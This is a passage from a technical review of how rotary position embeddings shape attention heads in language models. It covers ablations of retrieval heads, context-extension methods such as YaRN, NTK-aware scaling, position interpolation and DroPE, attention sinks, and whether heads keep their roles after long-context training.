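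Bayram tested whether the models need these heads by setting their outputs to zero. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling 87 retrieval heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while disabling 87 random other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 retrieval heads cut recall to 0.58, and disabling random heads again had no effect. Qwen evidently has some heads outside the detected set that can also copy the passphrase.

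Bayram then zeroed only some of the dimensions in each of OLMo-2's 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads. The model has roughly 84 such heads, though the number detected varies from run to run. The texts were 4,096 tokens long, with the passphrase halfway through. The table's last column gives the largest angle that any zeroed slow pair turns through over 2,048 tokens, roughly the distance from the passphrase to the question.

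| Dimensions zeroed per head | Slow pairs zeroed | Recall, slowest zeroed | Recall, random zeroed | Largest turn over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60–63 | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.5° |
| 16 | 56–63 | 0.885 | 1.00 | 1.2° |
| 32 | 48–63 | 0.175 | 0.98 | 6° |
| 48 | 40–63 | 0.115 | 0.87 | 32° |
| 64 | 32–63 | 0.070 | 0.375 | 166° |

Recall falls most steeply between 16 and 32 dimensions, when pairs 48 to 55 are also missing. These pairs may not be the most important, because a key that scores well above the others in the softmax can lose part of its margin with little effect until another key scores higher.

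In controls that also zeroed 16 dimensions, recall stayed at 1.00 when the dimensions were the fastest 16 or the 16 with the largest query weights. Zeroing the slowest 16 in other heads from the same layers also had no effect. Zeroing the slowest 16 in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 2.17 to 2.19. These are good controls for general damage, but zeroing those 16 dimensions lowered recall by only 0.115. When more dimensions were zeroed, the only control was zeroing random dimensions.

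The effect was larger in Qwen2.5-7B but less specific to retrieval. When Bayram zeroed the slowest 16 dimensions in 30 retrieval heads, average recall over three runs fell to 0.31 and perplexity rose by about 10 per cent. The same change in other heads lowered recall to 0.92. With the retrieval heads altered, recall on one set of samples was 0.28 in texts of 4,096 tokens and 0.22 in texts of 8,192 tokens.

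Bayram explicitly sorted the dimensions by rotation speed. Chiang and Yogatama write that they assume the same order, but Bayram describes their method as using the order in which the model stores its coordinates. Because these models use split-half pairing, deleting the last 32 coordinates in stored order would remove one coordinate from each of pairs 32 to 63, rather than both coordinates from each of pairs 48 to 63. Either way, all the deleted coordinates belong to the slower half of the pairs.

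The result went in the same direction in all five models that Bayram tested this way. The next table compares the models when about half the detected heads are altered and one eighth of the dimensions are zeroed. The loss is the difference in recall between zeroing the slowest dimensions and zeroing the same number of the fastest.

| Model | Heads detected | Loss from zeroing slow dimensions | Recall with other heads altered |
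|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 0.585 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The control failed for Mistral because altering its supposed non-retrieval heads did far more harm than altering its retrieval heads. This suggested that the detector had put the heads in the wrong groups.

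### Too few heads, or the wrong ones

An experiment that alters too few heads can miss the effect. When Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in one OLMo-2 head at a time, recall stayed at 1.00 for every head and every choice of dimensions. The other retrieval heads could still copy the passphrase.

The same problem appears with larger groups. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slow dimensions in 30 of 101 detected heads lowered recall by only 0.045, compared with 0.585 for 51 heads and 0.975 for all 101. In Mistral-7B, recall fell by 0.005 with 30 of 97 heads altered, 0.225 with 60 and 0.69 with all 97. Testing only about 30 per cent of the heads would therefore have produced a false null in both models, because it would have missed most of the effect of removing the slow dimensions.

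Coverage also affects comparisons between models. Thirty heads are about a third of the detected heads in OLMo-2-7B but about half in Qwen2.5-7B, which may explain some of the difference between their losses.

Which heads are selected also depends on the detector. Bayram's second detector feeds the model the correct passphrase as its answer and measures how much attention each answer token pays to the passphrase in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, both detectors selected only 22 per cent of the heads that either one selected. In OLMo-2, the overlap was 47 per cent. If the two lists are equally long, an overlap of 22 per cent means that they share only about 36 per cent of the heads on each list.

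Mistral's control no longer failed with the second detector. Zeroing the slow dimensions in half of the newly detected heads eliminated recall, while zeroing them in other heads left recall at 1.00. Recall was also eliminated in Qwen2.5-7B. Bayram reran only these two models with the second detector, each with one random seed, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With the first detector, Mistral's control result had already varied between runs, from 0.00 in one to 0.585 in another.

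Studies define retrieval heads differently. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document, measures the attention from the later copy to the earlier one, and treats the top 15 per cent of heads as retrieval heads. Chiang and Yogatama's measure of total attention would also select a head that spread its attention over all 20 documents without finding the answer. Because these definitions can select different heads, a study of whether retrieval heads survive context extension must use the same definition before and after.

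### Does a higher base change the number of heads?

Bayram also asked whether a higher base prevents retrieval heads from forming. In the main run, Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and Llama-3.1-8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47. If a higher base prevented them from forming, Llama-3.1-8B should have had fewer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base, because the models also differ in their training data, amount of training, tokenizer and attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of query heads share keys and values, whereas each head in Llama-2-7B has its own.

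The number of retrieval heads also varies when the base is fixed, which shows how much these factors could matter. OLMo-2-7B has the same base as Llama-3.1-8B but 87 retrieval heads. Repeating the detection with different random samples gave 33 to 42 heads in Llama-2-7B. In saved checkpoints from OLMo-2's training, the count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449, while the finished model has 81 to 95. A fair test would need two models trained identically except for the base.

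### What the faster pairs contribute

The fast pairs may even interfere with long-distance retrieval. Zeroing the fastest 16 dimensions raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points in each of the first three models Chiang and Yogatama tested.

In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) dropped a pair's contribution to the score only when the key was further away than the pair's wavelength, meaning the pair had turned more than once. Pair 0, the fastest, therefore affects only the nearest six tokens. They applied this to every head, without training, and tested five models on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 35.7 to 40.0, and three other models gained between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 38.2 to 35.2.

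The loss in Llama-3.1-8B seems to conflict with Chiang and Yogatama's finding that zeroing the model's fastest dimensions did little harm. However, they altered only retrieval heads and, if they sorted the dimensions by speed, only pairs 0 to 15. At a distance of 60,000 tokens, WavePrune removes roughly pairs 0 to 34 in every head. Some of the middle pairs, or some heads outside the retrieval set, may therefore be useful at long distances in this model.

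Du and colleagues also trained small models on a needle task with 2,048-token texts and tested them on 4,096-token texts. In the ordinary models, retrieval heads attended strongly to the needle in some texts and almost not at all in others. With pruning during both training and testing, the heads attended to the needle much more consistently. This fits the original argument that fast pairs are unreliable over long distances.

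"Slowest" also describes an average across heads. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo et al., 2025) measured the query and key norms of each rotary pair in Llama-2-7B and found that different heads favour different frequencies.

*FASA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chose dimension pairs separately for each head. It ranked each pair by how well its contribution alone identifies the tokens that score highest when all pairs are used. The best 16 of 64 pairs together found 55 per cent of a head's top 64 tokens, compared with 2 per cent for a random choice of tokens. A minority of pairs can thus identify many of the top tokens, but the remaining pairs still affect which tokens score highest.

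### Zeroing and un-rotating

Zeroing replaces a dimension pair's contribution to the attention score, A cos(ωΔ + φ), with 0. Un-rotating replaces it with A cos φ, which keeps the effect of content and removes only the effect of the distance Δ. To show that a head needs a pair's rotation, an experiment has to un-rotate the pair and find that performance falls.

For the slowest pairs, zeroing is a much larger intervention than un-rotating. Un-rotating a pair changes its contribution by at most its amplitude times its phase in radians. In Bayram's OLMo-2 experiment, zeroing 32 dimensions cut recall to 0.175, yet none of the 16 deleted pairs turns more than about 6 degrees between the passphrase and the question. Un-rotating them would change each contribution by at most 11 per cent of its amplitude. For the pairs deleted in the 16-dimension version, the limit is 2 per cent.

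Bayram suggests that retrieval depends on these pairs because they encode long-range position. But they hardly encode position over this distance, and the question doesn't indicate where the passphrase is. Content matching is a simpler explanation. The calculation makes it unlikely that retrieval depends on rotation, but doesn't rule it out, because even 2 per cent of a very large amplitude could matter.

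Zeroing a retrieval head's slow pairs may do more than weaken its match with the passphrase. In the Gemma 7B head that looks for apostrophes, a slow pair directs attention to the start token by default. If retrieval heads have a similar default, zeroing these pairs could also send attention to irrelevant tokens.

Results from very short prompts are further evidence that distance is not the main issue. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, studied unusually large query and key values, which cluster in the slow dimensions. When they replaced these values with an average while the model read its prompt, passkey accuracy in prompts of at most 128 tokens fell from 100 per cent to 9 in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and to 2 in Gemma-2-9B. Replacing small values instead did no harm. In Llama-3-8B, the slow pairs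 48 to 63 turn less than half a degree over 128 tokens.

This intervention affected all heads and also damaged other abilities. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell from 95.4 to 11.0 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its accuracy on questions about cities, which it could answer from memory, fell only from 99.4 to 88.2 per cent. The results therefore show that the large values are important for using information in a prompt, but Bayram's results are more specific to retrieval.

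Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether content is enough to locate the needed tokens. For each retrieval head in a Qwen3 model, they trained a small projection to compress the unrotated queries and keys to 16 dimensions. Matching the compressed queries with the compressed keys recovered over 90 per cent of the tokens the head needed. These 16 dimensions are learned mixtures of all the original ones, so they don't identify particular rotary pairs. The model also still used ordinary rotated scores to weigh the selected tokens, so rotation may still affect how much attention each receives.

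Models can also learn to work with few rotating pairs from the start, as the p-RoPE experiments showed. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential* lists GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Qwen3-Next among the models that rotate only 25 per cent of their dimensions. These examples do not show whether heads trained with full RoPE could do without the rotation.

Ji and colleagues removed rotation from most dimension pairs in models that had already been trained with full RoPE. In each head, they kept it in the pairs with the largest query and key norms, where removing it could change the attention score most. They also compressed the stored keys and values, then fine-tuned the models on 0.3 per cent as much text as the original training used. With moderate compression, Llama-2-7B's average on six short reasoning benchmarks fell only from 60.2 to 59.5. Fine-tuning could have adapted the heads to work without rotation,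 so the result doesn't clearly show which pairs they needed before. The tests described below, which remove rotation from extended models, come closer to showing this.

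## What happens to heads when the frequencies are changed without further training?

Changing the frequencies does not change the model's weights. A previous-token head should therefore keep its offset under YaRN and NTK-aware scaling but lose it under position interpolation, and the few measurements broadly agree with this calculation. The evidence on content heads conflicts. Their attention to distant text changes, but some extended models still find almost every needle in retrieval tests, while others find only those near the end of the text.

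### A previous-token head under each method

Take an invented head in Llama-2-7B that uses only pairs 0 to 7, each with an amplitude of 3. Every token has the same key, and each query lines up with the key one place back, as in the construction for previous-token heads. The score is

S(Δ) = 3 Σ cos(ω_i(Δ − 1)), for i = 0 to 7,

which peaks at 24 when Δ is 1. If a method slows pair i by a factor g_i, the pair contributes 3 cos(ω_i(Δ/g_i − 1)) instead, and its own peak moves to distance g_i. The table gives the total score at s = 8, before YaRN's temperature.

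| Distance Δ | Original frequencies and YaRN | NTK-aware scaling | Position interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| 4 | −6.3 | −1.7 | 22.7 |
| 8 | −4.2 | −5.4 | 24.0 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 18.9 |

Under position interpolation, a previous-token head's attention peak moves from distance 1 to distance 8 and becomes much broader. Of the attention that goes to the nearest 20 tokens, the previous token gets 99 per cent with the original frequencies but only 0.3 per cent after interpolation. The token eight places back then gets 16 per cent, and the tokens 5 to 11 places back together get 85 per cent. A current-token head would still peak at distance 0, but its peak would also broaden.

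YaRN leaves pairs 0 to 20 unchanged, so the peak stays at distance 1. Its temperature also sharpens the head, raising the previous token's lead over its neighbours from 5.1 to 7.5. NTK-aware scaling slows pair 7 by a factor of 1.26 and the faster pairs by less. The peak still stays at distance 1, but the previous token's weight falls from about 170 times to about 50 times that of the token two places back.

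The two methods differ more for a head with a longer offset. If the same head preferred the token 50 places back, YaRN would leave its score there at 24, but NTK-aware scaling would lower it to about −15. The small slowdowns add up over 50 tokens, leaving pair 1 misaligned by 81 degrees.

This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes the queries and keys stay fixed. This assumption holds in the first layer, where they depend only on the tokens, so the formula applies there to real heads such as Gemma 7B's previous-token head. In higher layers, the queries and keys change because the outputs of the heads below change.

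The perplexities given earlier for the first Llama 7B suggest that a model can tolerate some of this shift. At s = 2, interpolation would leave the invented head with 17 per cent of its nearby attention on the previous token and 65 per cent on the one before that. Yet at s = 2 Llama 7B predicted text slightly better at 4,096 tokens than the unmodified model did at 2,048, but by s = 8 it failed at every length.

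### Measured attention patterns

Zhong and colleagues compared the average attention of all heads in Llama-2-7B before and after extension. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original pattern was 0.05 with YaRN, 0.06 with NTK-aware scaling and 1.29 with position interpolation. This measure normally cannot exceed 1, so the figures must be on a different scale, but the divergence with position interpolation was more than 20 times that with either other method, which fits the calculation above.

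On texts of 8,000 tokens, all three methods roughly restored the average attention pattern that the original model had on short texts, whereas attention fluctuated when the frequencies were left unchanged. These models had some fine-tuning at the original length, so they are not strictly cases without further training. An average over all heads can also hide opposite changes in individual heads.

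In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared one position head and one content head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with and without YaRN scaling (s = 2). They found the position head by measuring how strongly each head's average attention favoured particular offsets.

The position head's average attention hardly changed. In a needle test of the content head, YaRN moved a substantial part of the last token's attention from some of the tokens around the needle to others. The paper attributes this difference between the heads to the frequencies each one uses.

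The result for the position head agrees with the arithmetic. The result for the content head is harder to interpret, because a different pattern is not necessarily worse, and the unscaled pattern fails past the trained length. Gelberg and colleagues also did not test whether restoring the head's old pattern helps the model retrieve more. The comparison covers only one head of each kind, so it illustrates their explanation but cannot show how common the effect is.

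### Needles beyond the trained length

Gelberg and colleagues also tested what extended models can retrieve. They trained a model with 494 million parameters from scratch on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested it at 2,048. Each test text contained four needles (seven-digit numbers, each labelled with a key phrase) at random places in a collection of essays. Depending on the task, the model had to return the numbers for several keys (multi-query), the number for one key (multi-key), or all the numbers that shared a key (multi-value).

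They ran a simpler, single-needle test on SmolLM-360M, a model trained on 600 billion tokens in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. They also used LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. The table shows percentage scores without training on long texts. DroPE is their method, which removes RoPE and briefly retrains the model.

| Model and test | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
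| 494M model, multi-query, twice trained length | 0.0 | 21.1 | 17.8 | 28.0 |
| 494M model, multi-key, twice trained length | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.5 | 41.6 |
| 494M model, multi-value, twice trained length | 0.0 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 23.3 |
| SmolLM-360M, one needle, twice trained length | 0.0 | 29.84 | 48.25 | 74.92 |
| SmolLM-360M, all LongBench tasks | 2.48 | 12.21 | 13.07 | 13.81 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, three LongBench tasks | – | 18.53 | 16.23 | 21.49 |
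| Llama-2-7B, three LongBench tasks | – | 21.88 | 19.14 | 26.08 |

With position interpolation, neither model retrieved anything. Displaced position heads alone could cause this, since copying a seven-digit number requires keeping neighbouring digits in order, but nobody tested that explanation here. NTK-aware scaling beat YaRN in the 494M model and the two larger models, while YaRN did better in SmolLM-360M. In Llama-2-7B, YaRN's average was below the unmodified model's 20.03.

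Gelberg and colleagues conclude that YaRN without retraining behaves much like cropping, which discards all but the last L tokens. Both kept perplexity steady up to twice the trained length but failed to retrieve information placed far from the question.

Their results at greater lengths allow a numerical check. They averaged the single-needle scores over all positions in the text. At s times the trained length, the last L tokens contain only 1/s of the positions, so a model that read those tokens perfectly and ignored the rest would score 100/s per cent. The next table compares this prediction with SmolLM-360M's scores.

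| Text length | Perfect cropping | YaRN | NTK-aware scaling | LongRoPE2 | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times trained length | 50.0 | 48.25 | 29.84 | 44.20 | 74.92 |
| 4 times | 25.0 | 25.62 | 14.37 | 26.20 | 55.00 |
| 8 times | 12.5 | 12.18 | 7.19 | 16.45 | 52.20 |

YaRN stays within two points of the prediction at all three lengths. NTK-aware scaling also loses about half its score each time the length doubles, as if it cropped the text and then missed some of the remaining needles. The comparison with cropping is therefore accurate for this model.

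In some models, heads can evidently still find needles further away than any text in training when the frequencies are changed without retraining. Wertheimer and colleagues trained models on 4,096-token texts, applied YaRN without further training, and ran three versions of the single-needle test. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored between 92 and 98 per cent at twice the trained length, and 99.8, 85.8 and 68.0 per cent at four times. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored at least 92.6 per cent on all three versions at both lengths. Cropping the input to the trained length would limit scores to about 50 per cent at twice that length and 25 per cent at four times.

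The two sets of models differ in several ways, none of which clearly accounts for the conflict. SmolLM-360M has a base of 10,000, while Wertheimer and colleagues used 500,000, and a higher base gives a model more pairs that barely rotate. But the 494M model has an even higher base, 1 million, and scored only 0.5 per cent on the multi-key test with YaRN. Wertheimer and colleagues' billion-parameter model scored 62.0 per cent on their easiest multi-key test at twice its trained length, compared with 73.6 per cent within it. The models also differ in trained length and size, and the details of each YaRN implementation may differ too.

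### Is the damage to content heads inevitable?

Gelberg and colleagues argue that no rescaling of the frequencies can extend a model properly without further training. Their argument has three premises:

1. Slow pairs do not complete a turn in training, so at their original speed they reach unfamiliar phases in a longer text.
2. A scaling method must keep these pairs within their trained phases, so it has to slow them by at least a factor of s.
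3. Content heads rely on the slow pairs, and slowing a pair changes its phase more at greater distances, so attention to distant content shifts.

They conclude that the failures on distant text are inevitable. Sakana AI, where most of them work, repeats the claim that scaling inevitably warps content-based attention in its summary, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*.

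Slow pairs, which do not complete a turn within the trained length, do exist, but the paper's example miscounts them. For 64-dimensional heads with a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 32,000 tokens, the paper gives at least five such pairs, but its own formula gives two. The error does not affect the argument, because Llama-2-7B, which has a shorter trained length, has 18.

The requirement to keep every slow pair within its trained phases is too strong. NTK-aware scaling slows only the slowest pair by the full factor of s. In the 494M model, pairs 12 to 31 are slow, and at twice the trained length all of them except pair 31 turn further than they did in training. Pair 13, for example, reaches 0.89 of a turn instead of 0.60. NTK-aware scaling still did better on all three needle tests than YaRN, which keeps all 20 pairs in range, contrary to the second premise. Evidently a model can tolerate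 a moderate number of unfamiliar phases, but too many are still harmful, since the same model scored zero with its frequencies unchanged.

The third premise, that phases shift, is correct, but the size of the shift varies greatly between slow pairs. If a pair's arrows start out aligned, halving its speed in Llama-2-7B changes the cosine of the angle between them at a distance of 4,096 tokens from 0.68 to −0.92 for pair 46, but only from 0.89 to 0.97 for pair 63. In models with a higher base, the slowest pairs change even less. The 16 pairs that mattered most to OLMo-2-7B's retrieval heads turn at most 6 degrees over 2,048 tokens, so halving their speed would shift them by at most 3 degrees.

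A head can also still match content after its phases shift. Under YaRN, a head that used only slow pairs would give each distance Δ the score it originally gave Δ/s. If the head could find matching content at every trained distance, the slowing alone should not stop it. The damage must also have another cause, such as pairs of different speeds whose phases no longer combine as they did in training, the larger number of competing tokens, or altered vectors from lower layers.

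An experiment by Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* bears on this premise. They removed the rotation from the slowest pairs of trained models, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia texts of 4,096 tokens. Removing rotation is the limit of slowing it, so it changes a slow pair's phase more than any scaling factor would, provided the pair would have rotated by no more than half a turn. The table adds how far the fastest of these pairs would have rotated over 4,096 tokens, calculated from each model's base.

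| Model | Perplexity, all pairs rotating | Slowest 10% un-rotated | Angle removed | Slowest 25% un-rotated | Angle removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.54 | 2.58 | 56° | above 100 | 235° |
| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 | 60° | 81.66 | 235° |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.6° | 2.29 | 12° |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.22 | 6.22 | 0.9° | 6.22 | 7° |
| Phi-3-small | 2.84 | 46.11 | 0.9° | 46.36 | 7° |

In the first four models, the harm increases with the angle of rotation removed. Removing up to 12 degrees does no harm, removing about 60 degrees does a little, and removing 235 degrees breaks the model. Slowing the slowest quarter of pairs in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by any factor would therefore not affect perplexity at this length. Llama-2-7B, however, depends on the rotation of pairs 48 to 57, even though they are slow by definition. This supports Gelberg and colleagues on the faster of the slow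 pairs.

Phi-3-small does not fit this pattern. Un-rotating pairs that turn by less than 1 degree raised its perplexity sixteenfold, even though such small rotations can hardly change an attention score. Un-rotating more pairs made almost no further difference. Oka and colleagues suggest that the model uses its slow pairs more because of its block-sparse attention, in which some layers attend only to selected blocks of text. This is hard to accept because the angles are so small. The test software could have produced the same result if it had paired the coordinates in a different order from the model.

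The experiment measures perplexity at 4,096 tokens. It doesn't test retrieval at long range, where even the slowest pairs rotate further, so it narrows the inevitability argument without refuting it. Some slowing changes how heads treat distant content, depending on the base, the distance and which pairs the head uses. The needle scores of Wertheimer and colleagues are the more direct objection, because they show YaRN succeeding without further training where it would have to fail if the argument were correct.

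### Removing RoPE after training

Gelberg and colleagues propose removing RoPE once it has served its purpose in training. Their method, DroPE, removes the rotation from every pair in every layer of a trained model. The model then trains a little more, at its original text length, until it works without the rotations. After that, it has no phases that could go out of range.

Models without RoPE (NoPE models) can still work out word order, but they learn to do so slowly. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if a text consists of one repeated token, every NoPE head spreads its attention evenly, and its query and key matrices receive no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust them. In a RoPE head, these matrices do receive a gradient.

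At the start of training, all the token vectors are nearly alike, even though real texts vary. A second theorem shows that in a NoPE model this similarity persists from layer to layer, which keeps the gradients towards any positional pattern small. Gradients measured at initialisation towards current-token and previous-token attention were larger with RoPE than with NoPE in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

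The timing of RoPE's removal matters for the same reason. The 494M model trained for 16,000 steps. Its final perplexity was 21.72 with RoPE throughout, 21.73 when RoPE was removed after 14,000 steps, 22.42 when it was removed after 8,000, and 23.77 with no RoPE at any point. RoPE can therefore be removed late in training with almost no loss of performance on short texts.

SmolLM-360M regained over 95 per cent of its original short-text performance within 5 billion tokens of retraining. After the full schedule, it averaged 53.4 on six short benchmarks, compared with 53.1 originally. Sakana AI says retraining takes less than 1 per cent of the original training budget, which matches the amount used to reach 95 per cent recovery. The finished versions trained for 30, 60 or 120 billion tokens, or 5 to 20 per cent of that budget.

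DroPE's advantage on long texts is clearest in needle retrieval. At eight times the trained length, SmolLM-360M with DroPE still found 52 per cent of the needles, about four times YaRN's score. The comparison in the 494M model is the fairest because its DroPE and RoPE versions had the same total amount of training, whereas the rescaled SmolLM models had no extra training. DroPE scored highest on all three tests in the 494M model.

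Across all LongBench tasks, though, DroPE's lead over YaRN in SmolLM-360M shrank to 0.74 points. On MultiFieldQA, one of the question-answering tasks, DroPE scored slightly lower than both YaRN and NTK-aware scaling for texts up to twice the trained length. Between four and eight times the trained length, it scored 30.1, compared with 20.1 for YaRN and 21.6 for NTK-aware scaling.

DroPE also needs a temperature for long texts. Gelberg and colleagues multiply the attention scores by 1 + 0.412 ln s in the 494M model and by 1 + 0.103 ln s in SmolLM-360M. They fitted these factors on held-out texts of the target length, so the method uses long texts for tuning, though not for training. The two coefficients differ fourfold, which suggests that each new model needs its own fit.

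Two larger projects have since adopted the method. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model that its developers grew in stages towards 120 billion parameters. They applied DroPE partway through the 9-billion-parameter stage. The loss rose by about 0.12 nats (a 13 per cent rise in perplexity), then recovered quickly.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares DroPE with YaRN in a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. Both versions were trained on long texts, and DroPE scored 85.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, against 76.9 for YaRN. Recurrent layers process tokens in order, so this model still has a source of positional information without RoPE.

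These results show that a model can learn to retrieve over long distances without any rotation. They leave open whether compressed slow pairs caused the failures under YaRN, because DroPE also removes the rotation from the fast and middle pairs, and the retraining can change every head.

### Heads that attend to the first token

A content head also relies on the attention sink when nothing in the text matches. Wertheimer and colleagues traced the failure of unscaled RoPE partly to the collapse of this sink. Whether the sink survives rescaling therefore matters as much as whether the head can still match content.

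The sink depends on a head's keys and queries staying in their separate clusters. The clusters are tight before rotation. In Llama-3-8B, a single direction accounts, on average, for more than 75 per cent of the total squared length of a head's keys and queries. As RoPE spreads a cluster out, the cluster's centre moves towards zero.

Wertheimer and colleagues calculate how far this can go in an idealised head whose keys all lie along one direction before rotation. Let α_k be the length of pair k's part of that direction, with the whole direction having length 1. As the text grows without limit, the strength of the cluster's main direction (its largest singular value) falls to

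max α_k / √2

times its value without rotation. The result lies between 1/√2, if one pair holds all the length, and 1/√d, if every pair holds an equal share. For a head with 128 dimensions, that is between 71 and 9 per cent. Because rotation preserves length, whatever the main direction loses goes into other directions, where some keys can line up with a query by accident.

The limit is the same at any rotation speed above zero, so slowing the pairs only postpones the spread. This delay can be enough for a finite window. Wertheimer and colleagues reason that position interpolation and YaRN keep the slow pairs from drifting further than they did in training, so the key and query clusters stay apart and the sink keeps working.

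In the Gemma 7B head that attends to apostrophes, the slow pair 118 favours the start token up to a distance of about 11,000 tokens. Halving the pair's speed extends that distance to about 22,000 tokens, beyond the end of a doubled window of 16,384. If the head's vectors stay fixed, YaRN would preserve both its check for an apostrophe one place back and its default to the start token. Position interpolation would preserve the default, but the head would check for the apostrophe two places back.

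Wertheimer and colleagues measured clusters and sinks only with the original frequencies, and inferred their claim about scaled models. Their benchmark results are consistent with it. At twice the trained length, YaRN without further training raised the billion-parameter model's RULER score from almost zero to 35.55 and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.14 to 45.09. A surviving sink could also explain the cropping that Gelberg and colleagues observed. If heads still attend to the first token by default but no longer detect a distant match, the model will keep its low perplexity but fail to retrieve the needle. Testing this would require measuring the sink's share of attention in SmolLM-360M under YaRN.

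According to the same theory, a model needs a cluster that stays partly together and finishes spreading within the trained length, so that longer texts don't spread it beyond what the model saw in training. Wertheimer and colleagues tested this by training models with RoPE on only half of each head's dimensions, keeping the usual range of rotation speeds. The unrotated half preserves some separation, but on longer texts the slow pairs in the other half still rotate beyond their trained range. The billion-parameter version scored 43.07 on RULER at the trained length of 4,096 tokens and 0.14 at twice that length.

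A second design, RoPE-ID, also rotates half the dimensions but uses only wavelengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens, so that every rotating pair completes at least two turns in training. With a temperature that depends on text length, it scored 39.15 at 4,096 tokens, 35.64 at 8,192 and 30.83 at 16,384. The ordinary model with YaRN scored 40.24, 35.55 and 30.25 at the same lengths. In this case, rescaling an existing model's frequencies without retraining worked about as well on long texts as training a new model with frequencies chosen for them.

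## Do heads keep their roles after training on longer text?

Retrieval heads, which copy facts from a text, mostly keep their roles. In Llama-2, Yi and Hunyuan models, largely the same heads did this before and after extension, and the Hunyuan heads did it more strongly afterwards. The evidence about position heads is mostly indirect. The rotary pairs with the largest queries and keys stay about the same, but under several extension methods this would happen whether the heads kept their old arrangement or learned a new one.

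### Retrieval heads before and after extension

Wu and colleagues, who introduced retrieval heads in 2024, compared Llama-2-7B with a version extended to 80,000 tokens by further training, and Yi-6B with its 200,000-token version. They gave each head a retrieval score, the share of a needle's tokens that get the head's strongest attention when the model writes them, averaged over about 600 needle tests per model. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above the threshold of 0.1.

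Head scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between models from different families. The low correlation is expected by chance, because head 5 in one model has no connection with head 5 in a model from another family. A correlation of 0.8 means that the base model's scores account for about 64 per cent of the variance in the variant's scores, so some heads may still have changed.

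The test texts ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, but Llama-2-7B breaks down soon after 4,096. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they scored it on longer texts. If its failures lowered every head's score by the same proportion, the correlation would not change, so the problem probably does not overturn the result. They also do not state how the frequencies were changed in the extended versions, so readers cannot attribute the result to a particular method.

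Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do report the frequency change in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. They extended Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by raising the model's RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million, then trained it on 200 billion more tokens. In a 128-dimensional head, this slows the 22 slow pairs by factors of 2.5 to 3.9, more than the factor of 2 needed to keep them within their trained range.

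Liang and colleagues ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by retrieval score at six points during the training and counted how many of the top 30 were still in the top 30 at the next point.

| Training tokens | Top 30 heads shared | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
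| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Two random sets of 30 heads would share about one head, so even an overlap of 24 is large. The set changed most during the first 20 billion tokens, the stage that includes the change of RoPE base. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new frequencies from that of the first long texts. It also covers only neighbouring points in training, but the losses add up to at most 13 heads, so at least 17 of the original 30 were still in the top 30 at the end.

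The number of heads above the threshold grew, and the average score of the original retrieval heads rose. Liang and colleagues conclude that the original training largely determines which heads retrieve, and that training on longer texts strengthens them.

Models whose frequencies never changed are a useful control. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144. Only a quarter of the layers attend to the whole text. In those layers, 64 dimensions of each head rotate, with a base of 100, and the rest do not rotate. The slowest pair has a wavelength of about 544 tokens and completes more than seven turns in 4,096 tokens, so longer text cannot take any pair in these heads outside the range of angles covered in training.

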